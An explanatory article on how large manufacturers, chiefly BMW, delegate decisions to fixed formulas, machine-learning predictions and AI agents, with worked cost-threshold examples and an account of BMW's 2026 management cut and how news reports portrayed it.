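# AI in the running of carmakers and other large firms, and whether it shifts power away from people

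## What does it mean for AI to make a company's decisions?

Large manufacturers use artificial intelligence (AI) to inspect parts, order stock, plan production and prepare decisions for managers, and some now plan to bring it into the work of their top executives. People often describe all of this as AI making decisions, though the arrangements are very different. A clerk who gets a low-stock warning from a program is still in charge, but has little to do if the program also picks the supplier and sends the order. To tell such cases apart, readers need to know who in a company decides what, which kind of software is involved, and how much of the decision the company leaves to it.

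### How a large manufacturer divides its decisions

A decision right is the recognised authority to settle a particular question in a firm, such as which supplier to use. Large manufacturers spread these rights over several layers. Shareholders are at the top and vote on a short list of matters, followed by the board, the executives, middle managers such as the heads of plants and purchasing departments, and the workers on the shop floor.

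German public companies have a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management board. According to BMW Group's *Report of the supervisory board* for 2025, the management board drew up the long-term business plan and the budget for 2026, and the supervisory board examined and approved both. The supervisory board, which includes employee and shareholder representatives, also sets the targets for management board members' variable pay. Shareholders voted 96.74% in favour of the pay system. The supervisory board intends to continue monitoring the use of AI across the management board's whole remit.

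Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide decision-making into four steps: initiating a decision, ratifying it, implementing it and monitoring the result. They argue that in large organisations whose managers do not bear the financial risk, contracts keep ratifying and monitoring separate from initiating and implementing. A company can therefore hand one step to AI and keep the others.

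BMW's two boards leave decisions such as ordering door seals to operations, the recurring work of making and delivering a firm's products, which includes purchasing, scheduling, quality control and staffing. Firms vary a good deal in how much of this work headquarters leaves to the plants. For *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012), Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen collected interviews with plant managers at almost 4,000 manufacturers in twelve countries. The interviewers asked how much a manager could spend on equipment without permission, and who really decided on hiring a shop-floor worker, launching a product, and sales and marketing. Plant managers in the United States, Britain and Sweden had the most say, and those in Greece, China, India and Japan had little. But differences between countries accounted for only about 15% of the variation, so firms in the same country can differ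 widely. The firms studied had 100 to 5,000 workers, far fewer than BMW. Bloom and his co-authors argue that plant managers learn to handle common problems themselves and refer rare ones upward, because every referral takes some of the chief executive's time.

Shop-floor workers make few decisions of this sort, but some can stop production. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes Toyota's account of the procedure. A worker anywhere on the line who notices something wrong pulls an overhead rope or presses a button. A lamp lights up on a signboard to alert the supervisor, and the line halts at the next fixed position. But a reader's comment under Toyota UK's *Andon* guide quotes the company's Kentucky plant as saying that its line stops only if the team leader who answers the call cannot solve the problem.

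### Three kinds of software

Suppose a car plant uses an average of four crates of door seals a day, and a new order takes four days to arrive. The plant needs 16 crates to cover the wait, plus a safety stock of four in case it uses them faster than usual, so the target is 20. Each day a program adds the crates on the shelf to those on order, subtracts any that the assembly line has requested but not received, and orders enough to get back to 20. If seven crates are on the shelf, eight are on order and no requests are waiting, the total is 15, so the program orders five.

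This is the oldest kind of software, which relies on fixed rules and optimisation. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) use the same quantities in a simulated supply chain. They assign a cost of 0.5 a day to each unit in stock and 1.0 a day to each unit a customer is still waiting for. The optimisation is a computer search for the target with the lowest cost. People fix in advance how the software calculates its result from the numbers it is given.

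Such a program usually falls outside the European Union's legal definition of AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only executes rules written by people, as well as long-established optimisation methods. The boundary is unclear, because the same guidelines, which are not binding, list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make a system AI. Still, a company can fully automate a decision without using AI.

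In machine-learning prediction, by contrast, a program derives the link between input and output from past data. For the door seals, the input might be past consumption, the production plan and the time of year, and the output an estimate that the plant will use six crates a day next week. In quality control, the input might be a photograph of a weld and the output the probability that the weld is faulty. A person or a rule still has to act on the estimate. If the formula for ordering door seals uses six crates a day instead of four, the target rises from 20 crates to 28 and today's order rises from five to 13, without anyone at the plant having to choose that number.

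An AI agent is software built on a language model, which is a statistical model trained on vast amounts of text. The agent pursues a task over several steps and can act in other computer systems. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, notes that software agents are old and gives automatic stock ordering as an example, but the older ones did a specific job within preset limits. A language model with access to databases, memory and other programs can read an email or a weather bulletin, break a goal into steps, place an order and adjust after feedback. It may also invent facts or give wrong answers in a confident tone, and finding out why it did something can require a long search through its logs. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents that work for long periods with little supervision.

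An agent has an advantage over a formula because it can use information in words. Joo and colleagues tested how agents use such information in a simulation where a typhoon warning put the chance of a three-day port closure at 50%. The importer would lose 12 units of supply in a closure, so a proportionate response adds half of that, six units, to its target. Supply chains run by agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a chain that followed this arithmetic, and most of them stocked up even at the wholesaler and the retailer, which the port does not supply directly. The warning raised the average costs of every agent-run chain. The increase was statistically significant for two of the four language models, but the test used only ten simulated demand patterns.

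A company can combine the three. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations on 1,320 ordering problems and scored them by normalised profit. With Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model since superseded, the formula alone scored 0.445 and the language model alone 0.494. The score was 0.501 when the model estimated demand and the formula set the order, and 0.538 when the formula made a recommendation and the model made the final decision. These two combinations contain the same parts, and an outsider would describe both as "AI ordering", but in the first a formula that people wrote still sets the quantity.

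### Five levels of delegation

Engineers have ranked automation by degree for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice from a ten-level scale, which Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment, to the levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to ask before each step, or let a mediocre one run unattended on an easy task.

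It helps to rank company decisions by how much of each one the company leaves to software. From least to most, the software may inform, recommend, act after approval, act within limits, or also choose the aims. For example, the same order for door seals would be handled differently at each level.

When a system *informs*, it shows, for example, that 15 crates are in stock or on the way against a target of 20. The planner, the employee responsible for stock, decides whether to order more, how many and from whom. No order exists yet, so there is nothing to reverse.

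When the program recommends, it proposes five crates from the usual supplier, but the planner still places the order and can make it eight or go elsewhere. A person overrides the software when they reject or change what it recommended or did. Baek and colleagues measured how much the person adds in a classroom experiment with 69 participants, who played three ordering problems built on real data. Participants who saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning, then entered the order themselves, scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the same software with no human. Participants who saw only the formula's recommendation scored 0.466, compared with 0.376 for the formula alone.

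When software acts after approval, it writes the complete order and sends it once a named person agrees, an arrangement known as human sign-off. The planner no longer composes orders, only accepts or refuses them. The planner can freely refuse an order before approving it, but cancelling it afterwards depends on the supplier's willingness. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping, since people who have disengaged from the work approve with less care. In the supermarket system that *Flowr* (2026) describes, an agent weighs suppliers by quality, reliability and price and drafts the purchase order. The draft goes to a human for approval and "simultaneously" to a second agent, which transmits orders to suppliers. The human can stop an order before it leaves only if the second agent waits for approval.

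*Acting within limits.* The company lets the software order up to, say, ten crates at a time from approved suppliers and passes anything larger to the planner, much as headquarters lets a plant manager settle routine matters. The planner sets or proposes the limits, handles the exceptions and reads the log. By then an order has already gone out, so reversing it means cancelling it or, once the crates arrive after four days, returning them or using up the surplus. Under the European Commission's guidelines, recommendations that a system applies automatically "become decisions". Baek and colleagues also tested a similar arrangement, in which the language model placed every order and participants could give it strategic guidance every four periods. The score was 0.464, no better than the software achieved alone, so in this small experiment people added value when they controlled each order but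 not when they gave only occasional guidance.

*Choosing the aims as well.* At this level the software also decides how much worse it is to run out of a part than to store it, a judgement that somebody in the company makes at all the other levels. It might accept more stoppages on the line to free up cash, or pay more for a supplier closer to home. A person can watch and can shut the system down. Feng and colleagues' observer is in a similar position, with activity logs and an emergency off-switch, though their agent still works on a request from a user. A shutdown stops further orders but does not restore the old aim or cancel contracts already signed in pursuit of the new one.

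The levels apply to individual decisions rather than whole firms. One purchasing department can let software order screws within limits, require a person to approve orders for door seals, and leave engine purchases entirely to people.

### Power, and three claims that often run together

Power in a company here means the ability to set aims, decide, refuse and reverse. Different people can hold these abilities over the same order of door seals. An executive sets the aim of holding less stock, a planner or an AI agent decides to order five crates, a worker who finds the seals faulty refuses them by pulling the rope, and a purchasing manager reverses the decision by cancelling the next delivery. Software that acts within limits takes over the deciding, but may leave the other three abilities with the people who already held them.

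Official rights are a poor guide to who holds these abilities. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who has the right to overrule a subordinate but knows much less about the matter will often approve whatever the subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate the real authority.

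In the study by Bloom and colleagues, some plant managers said that a decision was theirs but needed sign-off from headquarters, so the interviewers asked how often headquarters gave it. The answer "So far it has never been refused" earned the plant manager four points out of five for autonomy, and approval in about 80% of cases earned three. One can also ask how often a planner signs off an AI agent's orders. If the planner rarely refuses, the orders may be good, or the planner may have stopped checking them. To tell which, one needs to know how much time and information the planner has.

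These terms help separate claims that discussions of AI in business tend to merge. The weakest is that a firm uses AI, which is true even of a plant where a forecast appears on a screen and a planner does everything else. The claim that AI decides means that a particular choice takes effect without a person having made it, either because the software acts within limits or because the sign-off has become a formality. Evidence for that has to come from the limits, the logs and the overrides, not from a company's announcement that it has introduced agents.

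Whether people have lost power is a separate question, and any claim that they have should specify which people, because one group's loss can be another's gain. When an AI agent starts ordering the door seals, the planner loses a decision, but the executive who sets the agent's limits may control purchasing more tightly than before. People can also lose power without AI deciding anything. A fixed formula could have taken the same decision from the planner decades ago, and software that only provides information can weaken workers by reporting their speed to a supervisor. People as a whole lose power over a decision only to the extent that nobody, from the shop floor to the shareholders, can still set its aim, refuse it or undo it.

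## How does AI decide things in a car factory and its supply chain?

Most AI in a car factory works in two stages. A program first estimates something uncertain, such as whether a panel is cracked or how many parts the assembly line will need. A rule then turns the estimate into an action by weighing how serious one mistake would be against how serious the opposite mistake would be. The estimate comes from data, but people choose how much weight to give each mistake, and they can change what the factory does by changing those weights, even if the data stays the same. Factories use the same two stages to inspect parts, predict machine failures, schedule production and order parts. AI agents complicate this process because nobody has to write the weights down.

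### Inspecting parts

Hemmerle's BMW press release *Fast, efficient, reliable* describes how the company sets up camera inspection, one of the uses of AI it has brought into series production since 2018. Employees photograph a component from several angles and mark any faults in the pictures. A server then uses about 100 images to train a neural network, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its output matches the employees' markings. Training can take a night. After a test run, the network checks new parts by itself.

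At BMW's press shop in Dingolfing, Bavaria, sheet metal occasionally develops very fine cracks. Dust or oil on a sound part can look much the same, and BMW's older cameras sometimes rejected such parts. For the new system, employees collected around 100 images each of perfect parts, parts with dust on them and parts with drops of oil. Hemmerle reports that these false alarms no longer occur, and that such neural networks reach 100% reliability after testing and adjustment. Testing can't establish 100% reliability, because a network that misjudges 1% of parts would still get through 300 test parts without a mistake about one time in 20.

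With suitable adjustment, a network's output can serve as the probability that a part is defective. Somebody then has to settle how high that probability must be before the plant rejects the part. Let C_false be the cost of rejecting a good part, C_miss the cost of letting a bad one through, and p the probability of a defect. Rejecting the part is a mistake only if it is good, so the expected cost of rejecting is (1 − p) × C_false. Accepting it is a mistake only if it is bad, so the expected cost of accepting is p × C_miss. Rejecting is the cheaper choice when

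p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose, for illustration, that a false rejection costs €20 and a missed defect costs €980. The threshold for rejecting a part is then 20/1,000, or 2%. If a missed defect costs €480 instead, the threshold is 20/500, or 4%. Rejecting a panel with a 3% chance of being cracked has an expected cost of €19.40 in both cases. Accepting it has an expected cost of €29.40 in the first case, so the plant would scrap it, and €14.40 in the second, so the plant would build it into a car.

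If 50 panels a day have around a 3% probability of being cracked, raising the threshold from 2% to 4% saves 48 or 49 good ones and lets one or two cracked ones through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the company includes in the cost of missing a crack. A figure of €480 might cover the repair at a dealer but not lost customers or danger to the driver. The rule also depends on the probabilities being accurate. If panels that the network rates at 1% are actually cracked 3% of the time, the plant will accept them under either threshold.

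A plant can also send doubtful parts to a human inspector, and the same arithmetic shows when this saves money. Suppose a check costs €5 and is always right, and a missed defect costs €980. Accepting a part without a check is cheaper only if its defect probability is below about 0.5%, and rejecting it without a check is cheaper only above 75%. Everything in between goes to the inspector. This range narrows as checks get more expensive and disappears at €19.60, after which the rule sends no parts to a person. A manager who wants people to stay involved in borderline cases would then have to require it separately.

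BMW's own applications differ in how much they leave to people. At Dingolfing, a camera system checks the model badges on each finished car against the customer's order and alerts the final inspection team if they don't match. At the engine plant in Steyr, Austria, a neural network uses an image to determine whether an empty container needs strapping to a pallet, and the conveyor takes it to the right station without anyone's approval. In the terms introduced earlier, the first system informs and the second acts within limits. A mistake at Steyr would probably do no worse than send a container to the wrong place.

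At its plant in Regensburg, Bavaria, BMW has piloted a system that chooses what people should inspect on each car. According to BMW Group's *Artificial intelligence as a quality booster*, the plant builds about 1,400 cars a day, and virtually no two are alike. The software uses each car's model, equipment and production data to work out which checks the car needs, then lists them in order in a smartphone app. Trained specialists examine the car and record what they find. BMW calls the lists recommendations, and it gives no figures on whether the specialists now find more faults.

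When software chooses which checks a specialist makes on a car, it may leave out one that was needed without anyone at the plant noticing. For example, if it drops the tailgate check and the specialist keeps to the list, nobody records a loose tailgate, so the plant has no evidence that the check was needed. The company may learn of the fault only from a customer. Plants can guard against this by having specialists check some items at random, whether or not they are on the list.

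### Predicting machine failures

At BMW's Regensburg plant, cars move through assembly on mobile carriers, and a fault in the conveyor system can stop the line. Graser's *Smart maintenance using artificial intelligence* describes how BMW tries to catch such faults early. BMW needs no extra sensors, because the carriers already send data to the plant's control system. The data then goes to BMW's cloud platform, where an algorithm looks for irregularities such as fluctuating power consumption, odd movements or barcodes that are hard to read. When it finds one, the maintenance control centre receives a warning and assigns it to the technician on duty, who can have the carrier taken off the line and repaired elsewhere. BMW monitors the welding guns in its body shops in a similar way. Each gun makes about 15,000 welds a day, according to BMW Group's *Predictive maintenance*, and a dashboard shows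 maintenance staff the data from guns around the world.

Machines seldom break down, so a program has few examples of failure to learn from. It can more easily learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it, but someone has to choose how large a departure sets off the alarm. Suppose a motor's power consumption is measured every minute, and the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread around their average. If the alarm is set at three standard deviations from the average, a healthy motor will trigger it about four times a day. At four standard deviations, this happens about once in eleven days, but a failing motor has to get worse before it triggers the alarm.

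The best setting again depends on costs. Taking a carrier off the line costs roughly the same whether or not it was about to fail, so removal pays when the chance of failure exceeds the cost of removal divided by the cost of a stoppage. If removal cost €200 and a stoppage €10,000, to use made-up figures, the threshold would be 2%. A plant that puts a higher cost on stoppages will therefore send its technicians more warnings. NVIDIA (2026), the chipmaker, quotes a Siemens estimate that unplanned downtime costs an average large plant in the sectors surveyed $253 million a year. Siemens sells factory automation and has an interest in a high number, so a plant would do better to work out its own.

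BMW reports that the Regensburg system avoids around 500 minutes of stoppages a year in vehicle assembly. A car leaves the line every 57 seconds, so this equals about 526 cars, or roughly half a day's output when the plant was building up to 1,000 a day. The saving is useful but modest, and the figure comes from the company's own project team. Graser does not explain how the team counts avoided stoppages. Some of the carriers that technicians removed might have lasted until their next routine service.

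People still make most of the decisions here. The software issues a warning, and a technician finds the cause and chooses the repair. BMW is trying to have the software also recommend what technicians should do. The Regensburg team was working on adding suggested actions to the warnings. It also wanted the system to estimate how much time remains before a fault stops the line, so that technicians could decide which job to do first. Factory Genius, a newer assistant that BMW Group developed at Dingolfing, suggests solutions within seconds when a maintenance worker asks about a broken machine.

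### Scheduling production

A production schedule sets which machine does which job, and when. To make one, an AI system uses the orders and their deadlines, the time each job takes, and the machines, parts and workers available to search for the sequence with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a press has to stamp a batch of bonnets, which takes six hours, and a batch of doors, which takes two. Each hour the assembly line waits costs €300 if it is waiting for bonnets and €120 if it is waiting for doors. Stamping the doors first delays the bonnets by two hours and costs €600. Stamping the bonnets first delays the doors by six hours and costs €720, so the doors should go first. If somebody lowers the hourly cost of waiting for doors to €90, stamping the bonnets first costs only €540, so the bonnets go first. These numbers are invented too, but real scheduling software depends on similar weights,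 often set as priorities for certain customers or models.

A planner can work out the best order for two batches in their head. Ten batches can run in about 3.6 million sequences and twenty in more than two quintillion, so scheduling software rules out whole groups of bad sequences at once, or starts from a reasonable schedule and improves it step by step. Most of this is done with older optimisation methods, but machine learning can help by predicting how long each job will take.

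Daws (2026), in *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels*, reports that Siemens is developing AI agents that schedule production, with digital twins (software models of a factory) to check the schedules before release. These checks can show that two jobs need the same machine at once, or that a part will arrive too late. They are much worse at showing that the cost of waiting for doors should have been €120 instead of €90, because a schedule with the wrong priorities can still run smoothly. Siemens was still developing the agents in late November 2026, so they don't yet provide evidence of results in working plants.

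A planner can most easily step in before the schedule is released, by fixing certain jobs in place or sending the whole schedule back. After that, suppliers and other departments start working to it, and every change disrupts somebody. The planner may also find it hard to say why a schedule is wrong. The software has compared many alternatives, while the planner has looked at a handful and may have only experience to go on, such as knowing that a certain machine often malfunctions on Mondays.

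### Ordering parts

The program that ordered door seals in the earlier example topped the stock up to 20 crates, including four of safety stock. A company can choose the size of such a reserve with the newsvendor rule, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The rule applies most directly when a carmaker can order only once, for instance when it buys the last parts for a model about to go out of production.

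The first step is a forecast, which a machine-learning program might derive from past consumption and the production plan. The forecast has to include the uncertainty as well as the average. Let F(Q) be the probability that the plant will need no more than Q parts, C_short the cost of each part it lacks, and C_excess the cost of each part left over. Now consider adding one more part to an order of Q. With probability 1 − F(Q) the plant turns out to need it, and saves C_short. With probability F(Q) the part is left over, and costs C_excess. Adding parts is worthwhile for as long as the expected saving is greater than the expected cost. The two are equal when

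F(Q) = C_short / (C_short + C_excess)

Suppose demand follows a normal distribution with an average of 500 parts and a standard deviation of 50. A missing part costs €900, perhaps because a nearly finished car has to wait for it, and a leftover part costs €100. The ratio is 900/(900 + 100), so the company should order enough to cover demand with a probability of 90%. That means ordering about 1.28 standard deviations above the average, or 564 parts. If a missing part costs only €300, the ratio is 300/(300 + 100), or 75%, and the order falls to 534.

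| Cost of a missing part | Cost of a leftover part | Chance that the order is enough | Parts ordered | Missing, on average | Left over, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €900 | €100 | 90% | 564 | 2 | 66 |
| €300 | €100 | 75% | 534 | 7 | 41 |

The forecast is the same in both rows. If a missing part really costs €900 and someone has entered €300, the company loses about €2,000 more per order on average, even though the software calculates correctly and logs no error. An outsider would find the wrong figure hard to notice. If the forecast became twice as precise, with a standard deviation of 25, the order at the original costs would also drop, from 564 to 532. Someone who saw only the smaller orders could not tell whether the company was forecasting better or giving less weight to avoiding shortages.

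People inside a company may well disagree about these costs. A purchasing manager whose targets reward low stocks has reason to set a high cost for leftover parts, and a plant manager whose targets reward output has reason to set a high cost for shortages. Before companies had such software, the two could argue about each large order, but now whoever sets the costs settles the argument in advance for every order that follows. A planner can still override an order, and should if they know something the data leaves out, such as a coming strike at the supplier. But an override affects only that order, whereas changing the cost of a missing part affects all later ones. The costs assigned to a missed defect or an hour's wait for doors work the same way. To find out who controls automated decisions of this kind, we can ask who is able to change these figures and whether the people affected know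 what they are.

### What agents add

Unlike the formulas above, AI agents can use emails, manuals and wiring diagrams. NVIDIA, for example, has published a design in which several agents work together to investigate production problems in a factory, such as a failed circuit board.

On 23 November 2026 Arena Physica (2026), an American technology company, announced a global agreement with Mercedes-Benz to deploy its Atlas platform. According to Leggett (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz and Arena Physica scale AI agents for E/E production quality*, the AI agents help technicians diagnose faults, and the aim is to speed up electrical and electronic repairs on the production line.

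SiliconANGLE's *Arena AI raises $30M to accelerate innovation in hardware testing with Atlas* (2025) describes Atlas, a platform that uses manuals, circuit diagrams and design files to work out how a device should behave. Atlas compares this with readings it takes from test instruments such as multimeters and thermal cameras, then lists possible causes of the fault. Engineers can talk to it in plain English while they work.

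Suppose a new car's rear light stays dark. In earlier cases, the cause was a loose plug 60% of the time, a blown fuse 30% and a faulty control unit 10%. The technician tests the fuse and finds it intact. The probability of a loose plug is now 60/70, or about 86%, and that of a faulty control unit about 14%, so it makes sense to check the plug before taking out the control unit. An experienced technician does this without arithmetic. An AI agent could help most with a rare fault, or with a combination of equipment that the technician has never seen.

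Here the software recommends a repair and the technician carries it out. The technician can reject the diagnosis, though this gets harder if the work is timed on the assumption that the diagnosis is right. Arena has also announced a version called Atlas Edge, which would run directly on machines and let them diagnose and repair themselves. A car with a loose plug will still need a person or a robot to fix it for some time. Mercedes-Benz has brought humanoid robots into its production system alongside chatbots and language-model tools, but the robots do physical work and do not manage it.

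Arena, which sells Atlas, reported in 2025 that its customers had cut engineering hours by 35%, brought products to market 65% faster and improved the quality of complex products by 3%. SiliconANGLE gives no comparison with similar firms that didn't use Atlas, and the figures date from well before the agreement with Mercedes-Benz. The named customers included the chipmaker AMD, which used Atlas to test and tune graphics processors in development. That work is rather different from finding a loose plug on a moving assembly line.

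BMW uses AI agents for paperwork. Its European fleet business, Alphabet, serves companies with more than 50 vehicles. Their managers send long, unstructured emails asking for cars of several makes on various terms. Employees used to read each email and gather the relevant information from several computer systems. BMW Group (2026) reports that an agent now transfers the data to the company's internal applications and starts the necessary steps, while employees review and refine its proposals and step in where needed. BMW says the agent replaces around 90% of the manual tasks and that people still make the decisions.

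The 90% is a share of tasks, and it could be a much smaller share of working time if the remaining tasks are the hard ones. BMW gives no figures on errors or on how often employees change a proposal. Whether employees catch errors depends largely on what they look at. For example, a customer might email to ask for 60 vans and mention in the last line that 20 of them must be able to tow a trailer. If the agent misses that line, an employee who compares the offer with the email will catch the mistake, but one who reads only the agent's summary has no reason to suspect anything. Employees have formal authority over the offer either way, but they have real authority mainly when they check it against the email.

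A second BMW agent makes some decisions itself. The company keeps track of about 250,000 special tools worldwide, including casting moulds and templates, many of them at suppliers' sites. The agent drafts and sends inventory orders, which ask suppliers to account for the tools they hold. It then reviews the replies and approves the cases that raise no problems, so purchasing staff deal only with those that need their expertise. In the terms used above, this agent acts within limits, whereas the fleet agent prepares and recommends. BMW's phrase for the fleet business, "decided by people", therefore does not describe all of its agents.

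The tool agent runs on AIconic, a system of several agents that BMW introduced in its purchasing department in late 2024, at first mainly to search for information. Wonneberger, in *Greater efficiency and productivity with artificial intelligence*, counted ten agents and more than 1,800 active users, who had made 10,000 searches, or between five and six each. BMW said then that AIconic would in future carry out certain tasks without human supervision, such as monitoring supply chain data, writing reports and looking for possible improvements. By May 2026 an agent built on the system was approving suppliers' replies. Approving a reply commits the company to a view of which moulds it owns and where they are, which goes further than searching for information or writing a report, though taking stock of moulds is hardly the most sensitive part of purchasing.

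BMW Group describes the new process as leaner and more transparent but gives no measurements and does not define an "unproblematic" case. That definition determines which cases people review, as the 2% threshold does in inspection. If 95% of the 250,000 tools count as unproblematic, people review 12,500 cases in a full inventory, and if 98% do, they review 5,000. An agent may decide which cases are unproblematic based on a written instruction and what its language model learned in training, without anyone having entered the cost of a missing mould.

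BMW could still work out roughly where the agent draws the line by having people recheck the most doubtful cases it approved. If one in 100 of those hid a problem, the agent would in effect be treating an overlooked problem as 100 times as costly as a human check. Managers might find that sensible or reckless, depending on the tool. To change it, they would have to reword the instruction or set a firm limit outside the agent, then recheck another batch to see whether the line is where they want it. In the formulas for inspection and ordering, they can simply change a number.

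## What has BMW decided to hand to AI?

BMW already lets AI agents do some paperwork, including approving suppliers' tool inventories. It also plans to cut its management by about a fifth and wants AI agents throughout the company. In the autumn of 2026, news sites in several countries reported that BMW was about to replace a fifth of its managers with AI. But BMW has connected the two plans only loosely, and reports of them don't identify any manager's job that an agent will take over.

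### The management cut

BMW Group published its plan on 30 September 2026 in a press release titled "Agility, efficiency, AI-based innovations", and summarised it in six points. The first four covered products, profitable market segments, regional production and the value chain. The fifth was faster development through AI-based innovations, and the sixth was "efficiency and faster decision-making through 20 percent leaner management structures". In this summary, BMW linked AI to faster car development but not to faster decisions, which it attributed to leaner management.

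In its capital markets day presentation, BMW set a target for operating profit of 8–10% of revenue, according to Quartr's *BMW Group (BMW) Q2 2026 (Q&A) earnings summary* (2026). It hoped to reach that target through the Neue Klasse, its new generation of cars, as well as AI and regional strategies.

BMW wants 20% fewer "divisions and associated management functions" by mid-2027, according to a report by the news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *BMW schrumpft Topmanagement um ein Fünftel* ("BMW shrinks top management by a fifth"). The company will start with the heads of divisions, who are fairly senior, and expects effects on lower levels of management too. The agency added that the plan does not involve a large number of job losses. Cutting a management function doesn't necessarily cut a job, because if BMW merges two divisions, the head who loses the position may stay on in another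 role.

Monavista Daily's *BMW сокращает руководство и оптимизирует структуру* (2026), an article on a Russian news portal, cites unnamed sources who counted about 65 senior vice presidents reporting directly to the management board and about 400 management posts below them. The sources said more than 100 people could be affected, most of them in Munich. A fifth of the 65 is 13 and a fifth of all 465 is 93, so the sources either rounded up or expected a slightly deeper cut. BMW employs about 154,500 people, so 100 managers are roughly one employee in 1,500.

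### The job programme

BMW had announced a much larger reduction in the summer. *More speed, more efficiency* (BMW Group, 2026), dated 30 July, reports an agreement with the works council, the elected body that represents employees within a German company. It covers a "workforce restructuring program" that includes voluntary severance packages. In *Statement Dr. Milan Nedeljković, Chairman of the Board of Management* (Nedeljković, 2026), the chief executive praised "very quick progress" with the General Works Council and said the severance offer in Germany is for indirect functions, meaning staff who don't build the cars themselves.

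BMW did not say in its July release how many jobs it would cut. Vimal (2026) reported the same day, in *BMW agrees job cuts as Q2 profit dips 34.9%*, that the company had not confirmed the scale, while various media put it at up to 8,000. Two months later dpa still attributed the figure of about 8,000 worldwide to sources inside the company, although Quartr lists it in a summary of investor material from early August. That would be about 5% of the workforce. Many of the cuts will probably be in administration and development in Germany, and production is exempt.

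According to Quartr's summary, BMW will spend most of the cash for the programme in 2027 and get the full annual savings from 2028. The summary also says that restructuring costs led BMW to lower its forecast for its car business's reported 2026 profit margin.

Some reports conflated the job programme with the management cut. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Münchener Autobauer setzt auf KI* reported that BMW would eliminate every fifth management position with the help of AI, and that the job cuts were part of an agreed programme of voluntary departures. Monavista Daily also treated the management cut as part of the programme agreed in July. Readers could easily conclude that the works council had approved using AI to get rid of managers. BMW's July statements mention an agreement on the workforce programme but none on AI agents, and the company presented the 20% management cut only at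 the end of September. The two measures can still overlap, for example if a division head who loses their position takes the severance offer.

### Is AI replacing the managers?

Other outlets went further. Interia's headline, *Sztuczna inteligencja zamiast kierowników. BMW tnie 20 proc. stanowisk*, begins "Artificial intelligence instead of managers". Karal (2026), in *BMW, yönetim kadrosunu yapay zekaya devredecek*, told Turkish readers that BMW would hand its management staff over to AI. The headline of Euronews' *BMW's strategy* (2026) is closer to BMW's own summary and lists job cuts, AI and a €2 billion investment in Germany.

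These headlines exaggerate, but they have some basis in a statement attributed to Walter Mertl, BMW's chief financial officer. The day after the announcement, Monavista Daily paraphrased him as saying that the consistent use of agentic AI in all areas of the company is a key factor in more flexible and efficient development, simpler structures and faster decisions. This links AI to leaner management more strongly than BMW's six points, which list the two separately. The paraphrase is in Russian, so Mertl's original wording may have been weaker or stronger. In the July release, which quotes him directly, Mertl said AI was "already generating positive momentum across all areas" but gave only one example, the testing of car designs in simulation.

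Even if the paraphrase is accurate, agents can help to simplify a company without replacing its managers. Suppose BMW goes from 65 divisions to 52, each with one head. The remaining heads then have 25% more to manage on average. If agents only help them with the extra work by compiling reports and answering routine questions, the decision rights of the 13 departing heads pass to other people. If agents instead approve budgets or supplier changes that those 13 used to approve, AI has replaced part of their work. Mertl's statement fits both possibilities.

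For most of the uses of AI that BMW's executives have mentioned or that journalists have reported, nobody outside can say how much the company will leave to software:

| Use of AI | Stage | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing car designs in simulation | In use | Probably informs |
| Finding existing parts to use instead of new designs | Planned | Informs or recommends |
| Automating more internal processes | Planned | Unknown |
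| Agents in all areas of the company | Planned | Unknown |
| Agents in top-level decision-making | Reported for 2028 | Unknown |

The second use is the most concrete. According to dpa, BMW wants AI to help it see where it could use existing solutions or suppliers' parts instead of developing its own, and Nedeljković expects large savings from this. An engineer about to design a new bracket might learn that a supplier already makes one that fits. The engineer would still decide, but might find it harder to justify a new design to a manager who can see the same alternatives.

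Nedeljković, the chief executive, was vaguer about internal processes. He spoke of "making greater use of AI to further automate processes and increase speed" and, separately, of faster decision-making throughout the organisation. That could mean software that prepares proposals for employees, as BMW's fleet agent does, or software that also approves the simple cases, as the tool agent does.

### Why BMW is cutting management

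BMW's explanation starts with China, where its deliveries fell 30.2% to 117,815 cars in the second quarter of 2026, though they grew 7.6% in Europe and 11.9% in the United States. The car business made an operating profit of 2.3% of revenue, down from 5.4% a year earlier. Import duties in the US and the EU reduced that margin by about 1.25 percentage points. Nedeljković called the rapid deterioration of the Chinese market "the main trigger" for lowering the company's forecast in June. When it lowered the forecast, BMW Group also promised to speed up its cost cuts through structural and efficiency measures, three months before it published the plan with AI in the title.

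At the end of September Nedeljković called the Munich organisation "simply too big" and named costs as the greatest challenge. Costs explain the job programme better than they explain the management cut. If 8,000 employees each cost BMW a round €100,000 a year, their departure saves €800 million a year. If 100 managers each cost €400,000, removing them saves €40 million, or less if some stay in other roles. The car business's operating profit fell by €973 million in one quarter, so savings on managers' pay would make little difference.

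That makes BMW's stated reason for the management cut, faster decisions, fairly believable. For example, if a change to a car door needs the consent of four divisions, one after another, and each takes a week, merging two of them cuts the wait from four weeks to three without any AI. But if one of the merged divisions used to catch mistakes that the other overlooked, BMW may save the week and have to fix those mistakes later.

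The change of chief executive may also have played a part. BMW (2025) announced that the supervisory board had appointed Nedeljković, then the management board member for production, as chairman of the management board from 14 May 2026. Within five months the company had lowered its forecast, agreed on the job programme and presented the management cut. New chief executives often reorganise, and one who has spent years running factories may have strong views about how large headquarters should be.

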